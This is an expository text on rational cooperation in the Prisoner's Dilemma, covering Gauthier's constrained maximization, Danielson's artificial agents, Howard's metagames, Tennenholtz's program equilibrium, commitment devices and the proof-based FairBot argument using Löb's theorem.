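A straightforward maximizer gains only when he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, which raises his payoff from 1 to 3. He expects

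1 + 2rq.

Constraint pays if the first is larger, that is, if rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

The table shows what this requires at three values of r and gives both payoffs for agents with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 (p/q = 4).

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
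| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.70 | 1.36 |

When constrained maximizers are rare, they must be very good at recognising defectors. At r = 0.1, even if they always recognise one another, constraint is the better choice only if they mistake fewer than one in eleven straightforward maximizers for one of their own. The required ratio of p to q falls towards 2 as r approaches 1, so if p is less than twice q, constraint is the worse choice however common it is.

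For any Prisoner's Dilemma the condition is

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

The temptation T now matters to the choice, because a straightforward maximizer sometimes succeeds in exploiting his partner. The loss from misplaced trust matters most where defectors are common. If the payoff for cooperating alone were −2 instead of 0, the ratio required at r = 0.5 would rise from 3 to 5.

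### Two stable outcomes

For agents with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the two dispositions do equally well when r, the share of constrained agents, is 1/3. Above that share, an agent does better to be constrained, and each agent who becomes constrained makes constraint more attractive to the next. Below it, an agent does better as a straightforward maximizer. These results follow from the payoffs for two agents who each choose a disposition before they meet.

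| | Column is constrained | Column is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row is constrained | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| Row is straightforward | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Each agent does best by matching the other's disposition, whether constrained or straightforward, so both matching pairs are equilibria. Translucency turns a Prisoner's Dilemma between acts into an easier game between dispositions, but the agents can still end up in the worse equilibrium, where both are straightforward.

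How easy the game becomes depends on how accurately the agents read each other. If q is zero, Row does at least as well by being a constrained maximizer whatever Column does, as with transparent agents. If p is less than 2q, a straightforward maximizer does better than a constrained one even in a population of constrained maximizers, and the choice of disposition is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent who knows nothing about her partners might treat the two dispositions as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one proposed principle for the Stag Hunt, where it often favours hunting hare. Here it means setting r at 0.5, which favours constraint only if p/q is above 3. If p were still 0.8 and q were 0.3, mutual constraint would remain an equilibrium, but an agent following the principle would choose to be straightforward.

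Gauthier's definition partly protects constrained maximizers when they are few. One who knows r, p and q cooperates only when she expects to get more than 1 by doing so, so at r = 0.1 she would stop cooperating and get 1 instead of 0.90. But at r = 0.25 she cooperates because she expects 1.05, and straightforward maximizers still do better, with 1.10. When the protection does work, she behaves exactly as they do, so it gives nobody a reason to become a constrained maximizer.

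Constraint is more likely to spread if its few adherents deal mainly with one another. Suppose they are a tenth of the population, but half of their meetings are with each other. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, they now get 1.30 on average. Straightforward maximizers meet them less often than before and get about 1.02. So the argument for constraint can work for a small community of constrained maximizers where it would fail for the same number spread through the population.

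### When cooperators misread each other

In Gauthier's calculation, two constrained maximizers who fail to recognise each other both defect. But one may recognise the other without being recognised. She then cooperates and gets 0, while he defects because he has misread her and gets 3, although neither set out to exploit anyone. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation, and discusses the limits on the values of p and q.

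The effect is clearest when p and q are derived from the accuracy of individual judgments. Suppose a constrained maximizer recognises another with probability a = 0.8, mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one with probability b = 0.2, and makes her errors independently of her partner's. Then two constrained maximizers recognise each other 64% of the time. In another 32% of meetings one accidentally exploits the other, and in the remaining 4% both defect. Gauthier's formula treats every failure of mutual recognition as mutual defection, which gives each maximizer an average payoff of 1.64. Counting the accidental exploitation raises the average to 1.80, because the exploiter's 3 and the victim's 0 average 1.5, more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection.

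With these payoffs, the corrected condition is a/b > (r + 1)/r. It uses the chance that one agent recognises another instead of the smaller chance that they both do, which makes constraint somewhat easier to justify. At r = 0.4, the ratio must exceed 3.5. Without the correction it is 0.64/0.2 = 3.2, which is too low to justify constraint, but the correction raises it to 4, which is enough. The correction can also make constraint harder to justify. If the payoff for cooperating alone were −2, accidents would reduce the average to 1.48.

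An agent can read partners better than chance and still not benefit from constraint. If she recognises 60% of constrained maximizers and mistakes 40% of straightforward ones for them, her ratio of a to b is only 1.5. The required ratio never falls below 2, so constraint would not benefit her in any population. Being more trusting would not solve the problem, because it raises b as well as a. If she trusted everyone, both would be 1, and so would the ratio.

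### Choosing among others who are also choosing

So far we have assumed that an agent can take the share r as given. Franssen's main criticism is that this assumption limits Gauthier's argument to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He argues that two rational actors who confront each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

This criticism rests on the distinction between parametric and strategic choice, which Gauthier himself had explained in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983). Suppose Jane wants to go to Ann's party only if Brian will not be there. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely his father is to need him. Her choice is parametric because she treats her surroundings as fixed. But if Brian is also deciding, and wants to go only if Jane will be there, the choice is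 strategic because each has to consider what the other is likely to choose.

Gauthier treats the choice between cooperating and defecting as strategic, but the choice of a disposition as parametric, which Mintoff calls inconsistent. The difference matters in the Stag Hunt between dispositions. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, Row should choose constraint if she thinks Column is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, and the same goes for Column's choice given what he expects of Row. If they both expect constraint, they are both right to choose it, but the same is true of straightforward maximization, and they cannot work out which to expect just from the fact that they are both rational.

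In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier called the choice of a disposition only "a heuristic device" for showing which disposition is best to have. Mintoff replies that the difficulty remains, because which disposition is best still depends on the dispositions of other agents. Gauthier would have to explain why those dispositions should count as fixed when other agents' choices do not.

The criticism hardly weakens the argument about transparent agents. A transparent constrained maximizer gets at least 1 whatever her partner is like, and a transparent straightforward maximizer never gets more than 1, so Row does not need to predict Column's choice. For translucent agents, the criticism defeats any claim that rational agents as such would choose constraint, but the argument is still useful as advice to newcomers. Someone who joins a trade or moves to a town will usually find that the people there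 change their characters slowly, if at all, and can treat r as something to estimate.

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, the philosopher Howard Sobel (1987) raises a related doubt by asking what happens if an agent thinks that other agents' dispositions depend on her own. With the translucent payoffs above, if Column would copy Row's disposition, Row gets 1.8 by being constrained and 1 by being straightforward. If Column would adopt the opposite disposition, Row gets 0.8 by being constrained and 1.4 by being straightforward. Dependence can therefore strengthen Gauthier's case or defeat it, and he needs to explain which kind to expect.

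Sobel also argues that Gauthier's conclusion does not hold for all transparent agents. His counterexample has two constrained maximizers, Row and Column, and one straightforward maximizer, Level. If all three defect, Row gets 2. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, Row gets 3, so by Gauthier's definition she should cooperate, and so should Column. Level benefits from their cooperation without contributing, even though they know he is a straightforward maximizer.

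Suppose, for example, that each player who cooperates loses 1 and gives each of the others 2. Level then gets 6 by defecting, but would get only 5 if he were constrained and cooperated. If Row became straightforward, Column would get only 1 by cooperating without her, so he would stop cooperating, and she would get 2 instead of 3. Constraint therefore benefits Row and Column but not Level.

In a two-player game, an agent loses nothing by refusing to cooperate with a defector. In this three-player game, Row and Column can exclude Level only by giving up their own gains from cooperating. They might announce that they will cooperate only if all three do, and if this persuaded Level to cooperate, everyone would get 5. But if Level still defected, they would get 2 instead of 3 by carrying out the threat, and by Gauthier's 1994 test they should not carry it out. The argument for constraint is therefore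 much stronger for pairs than for groups in which nobody can keep a free rider from benefiting.

### Danielson's players

All these arguments compare only two dispositions. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson wrote computer programs with a wider range of dispositions and ran them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program can examine its partner before it chooses. Two programs meet only once, and unlike Hume's farmer, a program cannot reconsider when it is time to act.

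Danielson thought that Gauthier's conditional cooperator, the constrained maximizer, was too generous. It cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including unconditional cooperators, who would go on cooperating if it defected. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return and would defect otherwise, so it exploits unconditional cooperators.

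*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) compares two merchants. One, a conditional cooperator, always sells at a fair price but gives nothing away. The other, a reciprocal cooperator, sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

The table gives the payoff to the player named at the left when it meets each type.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
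|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages assume that all four types are equally common, and other mixtures would change them. But in any mixture of these types, the reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator, because they score the same against three of the types and the reciprocal cooperator gets 3 instead of 2 against the unconditional cooperator. Neither can be exploited, because neither cooperates with a partner who defects. However, no program is best against every possible partner, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is somewhat vague what should count as success when any two programs can meet.

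The payoff of 2 that reciprocal cooperators get from each other depends on how Danielson wrote their rule. Philipps argues that two players who follow the bare rule cannot safely trust each other, because each is ready to exploit a partner who cooperates first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson constructed an approximation of the rule that does cooperate with itself. Philipps suggests a simple default: two players with the same rule should cooperate when the rule does not settle what to do. He notes that Danielson had proposed a more restricted version.

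### A moral monster?

According to Philipps, Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". The reciprocal cooperator treats the unconditional cooperator, which has done nothing wrong, as badly as the defector does, only because it can. In the merchant's shop, trusting and timid customers pay too much.

Unlike a simple defector, the reciprocal cooperator does constrain its pursuit of its own interest. When it meets another of its kind, it accepts a payoff of 2, although a player free to defect at the last moment could take 3. It accepts this constraint only towards partners who would not otherwise have cooperated with it.

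The charge that reciprocal cooperation is immoral is also a problem for Gauthier. He recommended constrained maximization because it yields higher payoffs than straightforward maximization, but reciprocal cooperation yields payoffs at least as high as constrained maximization, and sometimes higher. If he rejects reciprocal cooperation as immoral, he is using a moral judgment to choose between dispositions, when his argument was meant to derive morality from rational choice without moral assumptions.

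He could answer that rational agents would never be unconditional cooperators, because unconditional cooperators do badly against defectors. If nobody cooperates unconditionally, conditional and reciprocal cooperators get the same payoffs, and an agent loses nothing by choosing conditional cooperation, the more decent disposition. But then the case for decency depends on there being nobody to exploit. With even one unconditional cooperator among a thousand partners, a reciprocal cooperator would get a higher payoff than a conditional one.

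Danielson also defended the reciprocal cooperator on moral grounds, by asking what kind of society each rule would produce. Conditional cooperators cooperate with unconditional ones, so in a population of only these two types everyone gets 2, and nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from becoming common. Once they are more than half of the population, a newly arrived defector can exploit them to get more than 2 on average and do better than anyone else. This cannot happen among reciprocal cooperators. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest reciprocally, a reciprocal cooperator gets 2 + x and a newly arrived defector gets 1 + 2x, which is less as long as any reciprocal cooperators remain. The unconditional cooperators get only 2x, so they tend to disappear.

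A farmer can likewise get rid of foxes by killing the rabbits they eat. Philipps takes this example from Gauthier and objects that the method is unacceptable when the rabbits are people. It would mean eliminating careless people to ruin profiteers, or driving out asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He thinks a state that accepted such reasoning would have given up any claim to be moral.

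Philipps's objection is convincing as a moral judgment, because a policy that protects cooperation by ruining the most cooperative people harms those it was meant to protect. The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, even apart from morality, because defectors reduce the number of agents they can exploit. When they arrive among conditional cooperators, they exploit the unconditional ones, who then do worse than the conditional ones and should become rarer without anyone else exploiting them.

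Other players might also make exploitation unprofitable. Philipps considers a rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators because of what they do to others. If some conditional cooperators adopt this rule and become punishers, a reciprocal cooperator still gains 1 over an ordinary conditional cooperator whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator, but loses 1 whenever it meets a punisher. It therefore comes out ahead only if unconditional cooperators outnumber punishers. Punishers also lose, because they get 1 against a reciprocal cooperator instead of the 2 an ordinary conditional cooperator would get. Danielson himself argued for a version of conditional cooperation over reciprocal cooperation in the repeated games that the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied.

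Bargaining takes time, which Philipps gives as another reason to doubt that the reciprocal cooperator is more rational. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores strongly advanced modern capitalism by selling at fixed low prices, although the original reasons for fixed prices were religious and moral. A merchant who haggles over every sale earns more from trusting customers, but he has to haggle with all the others too. If finding out whether a customer would pay too much costs him k, and he gains 1 from each one who would, haggling pays only if the share of such customers is greater than k.

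## Strategies that take the other player's strategy as input

Danielson's programs examine partners that may be examining them, and a pair of conditional rules does not always determine a single outcome. Two imitators have two consistent outcomes, both cooperating or both defecting, and an imitator paired with a player who does the opposite of its partner has none. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an example from advertising. Two shops each offer a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 lower than the other, so no pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

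The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided such cases by limiting what a rule can respond to. Later writers had players submit programs that respond to the text of the partner's program rather than to the partner's action.

### Howard's metagames

In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), Howard arranged games in levels, so that a rule on one level can respond only to choices on the level below. The bottom level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, written [PD], where each player picks an act. In the game above it, C[PD], Row still picks an act, but Column picks one of four responses to it: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. This game has the same payoffs as that of Hume's two farmers, and its only equilibrium in pure strategies is still mutual defection.

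One level higher, in RC[PD], Row chooses one of two acts against each of Column's four responses, which gives her 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The table shows four of them, with Row's payoff first.

| Row's rule | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column imitates | Column opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
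| Cooperate if Column always cooperates or imitates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Cooperate only if Column imitates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Every cell has exactly one outcome. Column's response determines Row's act through her rule, and her act then determines his.

Mutual cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at this level. If Row cooperates only with an imitator and Column imitates, both get 2. Column would get 1 by always defecting and 0 by always cooperating or opposing. Row would get 1 by defecting against an imitator, so neither gains by changing. Column's imitation is also in equilibrium with the rule in the third row, and it is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect. None of Row's other 13 rules belongs to an equilibrium in pure strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard showed that mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium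 in CR[PD], where the players' roles are reversed, and in every higher game.

Row's rule in the bottom row amounts to Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, and the rule above it is close to Gauthier's constrained maximization. Whatever Column does, the bottom rule does at least as well as any of the other 15, so Row has a good reason to adopt it. Column can work this out, and his best reply is to imitate. The case for cooperation within RC[PD] is therefore strong.

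But it is unclear who decides that the players are in RC[PD] rather than C[PD], where the same kind of reasoning leads both to defect. If both players want to be the one who imitates, there are again two possible outcomes. If both want to cooperate only with imitators, neither supplies the simple response that the other's rule needs as input. Going up a level does not help, because there is always another level above it, and the games soon become enormous. In the game above RC[PD], Column chooses an act for each of Row's 16 rules, so he has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may explain why Howard's model had few applications.

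They also point out a puzzle about timing. If the players act simultaneously, Column cannot see Row's move before choosing his own, so he cannot imitate it. Showing her that he intends to imitate her would not help, because he would still gain by dropping that intention.

### Programs that read programs

A program that can read another program's text can respond to it without waiting for it to act. The economist Preston McAfee studied games between such programs in 1984, J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the metagames) in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), J. V. Howard traced the idea of having programs play instead of people to Axelrod's tournaments.

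*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on a principle John von Neumann set out in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file. The program itself or another program can read that file and compare it with other files.

Take any game for two players, with payoffs u₁ and u₂ that depend on both players' acts. In the program game based on it, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂. A computer runs each program and gives it both texts as input. Each program outputs an act, or a lottery over acts. Player 1's payoff U₁(p₁, p₂) is the expected value of u₁ given these outputs, and U₂(p₁, p₂) is the expected value of u₂. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if

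U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q)

for every program q that the player could have submitted instead. In other words, a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The definition requires every program to produce an output, but two programs that each simulate the other might never stop. Tennenholtz therefore used a simple language without loops, in which every program stops, and assumed that a player who submits a faulty program gets a very low payoff.

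Reading the text removes the circularity, because the text is complete before the programs run. Kalai and colleagues apply the same remedy to the two shops. Each advertisement must state a posted price and a rule that responds to the competitor's posted price, not to the price the competitor finally charges. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

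### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its partner's text with its own. If the two are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

To make the comparison, the program needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz's language provides this directly, through a name that stands for the text of the program in which it occurs. In a language without such a name, the programmer cannot just paste a full copy of the program into itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. But she can do it with a template:

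1. She writes out the whole program, leaving a gap at the place where the program will store some data.
2. She fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks and with its gap still empty.
3. When the program runs, it takes the stored template and fills the gap in the same way. This produces the program's full text, which it can then compare with its partner's.

J. V. Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" when given any other program.

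Two exact-copy programs are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit the program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program, the texts differ and Column's program defects, so Row gets 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The same argument applies to Column, so neither player can gain by switching programs. The proof works for any Prisoner's Dilemma because it requires only that R > P > S.

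The program is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate in return, so a player who submits it always gets at least 1. However, it defects against every program whose text differs from its own, including unconditional cooperators, which it exploits, and conditional cooperators that would have cooperated in return.

The program's output must also bind the player. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs can be separate from the authority that carries out the acts. If Row can override her program's output, the program is not her decision function, and submitting it does not solve the assurance problem.

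In a program game, the players are the people who submit the programs. This answers an objection J. V. Howard considered, that two players with the same program are effectively the same individual and so are not really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection would be serious if the programs were the players. The people who submit them have opposed interests, since each would most like to defect while the other cooperates, and each could have submitted a different program. Row has a reason to submit the exact-copy program, even if she doesn't believe that she and Column think alike, because her choice changes what Column's program does.

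### What else programs can sustain

The same method works in other games and for other outcomes. To state the general result, let v₁ be the lowest payoff that Column can hold Row to when she makes her best reply to whatever he does, and let v₂ be the lowest payoff that Row can hold Column to in the same way. In a two-player game, each player's value is also the most that player can guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, both values are 1, because a player whose partner always defects can still get 1 by defecting.

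Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when it gives player 1 at least v₁ and player 2 at least v₂, and the players could produce it by each choosing an act or a lottery over acts. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it.

The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program. The players first pick a target, which is the pair of acts or lotteries they want. Both submit the same text, which contains the whole target and the most effective punishment for each player. If the partner's text is identical, the program plays its own part of the target. Otherwise it punishes. The program's act depends on which player it is playing for, so two identical texts can choose different acts. If player 1 submits a different text, she gets at most v₁, and player 2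 likewise gets at most v₂. The target gives each player at least that much. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than this value, because she could submit a program that ignores her partner's text and guarantees it.

In a repeated game, players punish a defection in later rounds. Here the program can punish in the only round, because it detects a different text before it acts. It will do so even when punishing harms its owner. The farmer who threatened to let the shared lane go to ruin could submit a program that would do so if his neighbour's program had the wrong text. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the farmer could not carry out that threat if he deliberated, but the program would carry it out without deliberating.

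### Commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general theorem about commitment devices, which can be programs, contracts, advertisements or agents. Each player picks a device, which determines the player's act based on the partner's device. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. The lawyers all know one another's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else.

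Hiring a flexible lawyer never gives a spouse a lower payoff than hiring a tough one or having none, and it gives a higher payoff if the other spouse has a flexible lawyer. Both can therefore hire flexible lawyers and get 2. The commitments are voluntary, because a spouse can always appear without a lawyer and choose an act that the other side's lawyer cannot see in advance.

Some games need more than this. Suppose each of two players can fight or relinquish.

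| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best outcome that treats both players alike is for a fair coin to decide which one fights and which relinquishes, giving each an expected payoff of 5. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover this outcome because his programs randomize independently, so they would sometimes both fight or both relinquish. The best they can do is for each to relinquish with probability 3/8, which gives each player an expected payoff of 3.125.

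Kalai and colleagues give each player an expected payoff of 5 without a coin or an outside mediator. Each player submits the agreed plan and a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is below 1/2, Row fights and Column relinquishes; otherwise they do the reverse. Neither player can bias the lottery, because the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as the other player's number is random. A player who submits a different plan gets at most 2, because the other player's device then fights. The loser of the lottery would get 2 instead of 0 by fighting too, but the device relinquishes on that player's behalf.

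Kalai and colleagues prove that, with lotteries of this kind, every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary devices that can sustain any average of its outcomes that gives each player at least the guaranteed minimum. The full result usually needs infinitely many devices, but a finite number can approximate it as closely as desired.

Devices can also pass on information. In another of their examples, a treasure is buried in one of three places, each equally likely, and it takes two people to dig it up. The two players live at different places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at her own. If they cannot communicate, they will meet at the treasure at most two times in three. Suppose, though, that each player can choose between a stubborn device, which stays at home, and a flexible one, which goes to the partner's home if the partner's device is stubborn and to the third place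 if it is flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at her home, they always meet at the treasure. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a general result for players with private information, with the added condition that no player gains by acting as if her information were different.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by submitting something else, since no program gets more than 1 against a partner who always defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, as in RC[PD].

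Players can also cooperate at many different rates. Suppose Column always cooperates while Row cooperates only 60% of the time. Row gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and Column gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Column still gets more than its guaranteed 1, so a pair of identical programs can sustain this arrangement. Another pair can sustain the same arrangement with the roles swapped. If the players choose among these two programs and the original exact-copy program, they face a new game.

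| | Column submits the equal text | Column submits the text favouring Row | Column submits the text favouring Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row submits the equal text | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row submits the text favouring Row | 1, 1 | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |
| Row submits the text favouring Column | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 2.4 |

Each matching pair is an equilibrium. The players no longer have to worry about exploitation, but they have to agree on a text, and they disagree about which one is best. If each insists on their preferred text, both get a payoff of 1.

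Kalai and colleagues compare choosing devices to a sale in an estate agent's office with many contracts, where the sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking, but fairly likely to if they talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Talking can help players coordinate on programs in the same way. Once Row and Column have agreed on the equal text, a player who secretly submits another gets at most 1 instead of 2, so neither has to trust the other to keep the agreement.

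Players who cannot talk need some other way to find the same text. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, suggests a default, such as the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the table this would be the equal text, with a total of 4 instead of 3.6. But a default helps only if both players already know it. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) treats the procedure for making commitments as something that can be designed, and proves that a suitable procedure can always achieve a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Whoever designs the procedure then has to solve the problem instead of the players, who still have to adopt the procedure.

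### When the wording differs

Even players who agree on an outcome may fail to submit the same text. J. V. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to a program makes it count as a different type of player, although it behaves as before. Changing a comment or renaming a variable has the same effect. Suppose two programmers want to submit an exact-copy program, but each independently picks one of 100 equally likely wordings. They match one time in a hundred, so they get 1.01 on average, hardly more than two defectors get. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their partners' programs instead of comparing texts.

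A program could delete comments and spaces before comparing, to remove the most trivial differences. Cooperating with any program that behaves the same way, however it is written, would be better still. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Suppose one existed. For any program M, we could write one program that runs M and then defects, and another that simply defects. These two behave alike exactly when M stops, so we could use the procedure to decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

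The proof does not rule out a program that recognises many of the partners it is likely to meet, and in a restricted language a program may be able to recognise them all. A more practical objection is that requiring identical behaviour is too strict. Conditional and reciprocal cooperators, for example, treat unconditional cooperators differently but have good reason to cooperate with each other.

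Van der Hoek and colleagues make each player's strategy depend on what the players do rather than on a comparison of texts. They write the conditions as formulas in a formal logic, such as one for "I cooperate if and only if my partner does". An outcome is coherent if every player's act agrees with the condition in that player's rule. The wording of the conditions doesn't matter, so mutual cooperation is still coherent if Row's condition is that Column cooperates and Column's is that Row does not fail to cooperate. Neither player can be exploited in a coherent outcome, since each cooperates only if the other does.

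But this brings back the difficulty that Howard's levels and Tennenholtz's texts had removed. Mutual defection is coherent for these two players as well. If Row's rule is to cooperate if and only if she defects, no outcome is coherent, whatever Column does. If each player's rule is to cooperate if and only if that same player cooperates, all four outcomes are coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. Rules that respond only to past moves meet this condition, but the rules of two players who meet once and condition on each other's present acts do not.

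Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is easy, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many players or moves. This hardly matters in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only four outcomes to check. The difficulty there is deciding what to do when several outcomes are coherent, or none are. A computer running these rules would need a further instruction, such as "cooperate if mutual cooperation is coherent, and defect if nothing is". With that instruction, two imitators would cooperate and get 2 each, and a player who switched to always defecting would get 1.

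## Cooperating on a proof about the other program

If two agents both follow the rule "cooperate if and only if my partner does", two outcomes are consistent with it: both cooperate or both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) changed the rule so that it allows only one outcome. Their program, FairBot, reads its partner's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. It doesn't run its partner's program or require the partner's code to match its own.

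### Formal proofs and Löb's theorem

A formal proof is a list of statements in a fixed notation. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof. FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA is only about numbers, but a program can be encoded as a number, just as a computer stores text as digits. A statement about what the program does can then be written as a statement about numbers, which may be provable in PA.

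Proofs can be encoded in the same way, so PA can also express facts about its own proofs. For any statement φ, logicians write □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ in PA". *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that □φ can itself appear as a line in a PA proof, whereas "PA proves φ" is a claim we make about PA from outside.

One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") for every φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do this only for statements that it also proves outright:

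**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For most statements, Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove. It helps two FairBots cooperate because PA can prove, from their code alone, that a proof of their cooperation would cause them to cooperate.

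### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Vladimir Slepnev first proved that both are true. In the version that Barasz and colleagues give, PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, and vice versa. This follows from the programs' code.
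2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof that both cooperate can extract a proof that each one does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that each program cooperates. Each FairBot finds the proof about its partner, and both cooperate.

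Lines 1 to 4 show only that both programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they do. The argument behind Löb's theorem shows why such a proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines this argument in words. Let Ψ be the statement "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". A standard technique in logic lets us write a statement that refers to itself in this way.

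1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can verify that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ has a proof". Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
3. This is just what Ψ states, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The self-reference in Ψ avoids an infinite regress in which FairBot 1 would have to prove that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something, and so on. Neither program has to wait for the other to act, because the proof exists whether or not anyone has run the programs.

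Many people who accept this argument still find it hard to imagine reasoning that way themselves. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives an easier argument, based on an idea of James Payor's. A player betrays its partner if it defects even though there is a proof that the partner cooperates. A fair player now cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its partner does not betray it.

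If there is a proof that a fair player's partner cooperates, there is also a proof that the partner does not betray the fair player, because betrayal involves defecting. The fair player therefore cooperates, so fair players never betray anyone. If two fair players can each prove that the other is fair, each can also prove that the other will not betray it, and both cooperate.

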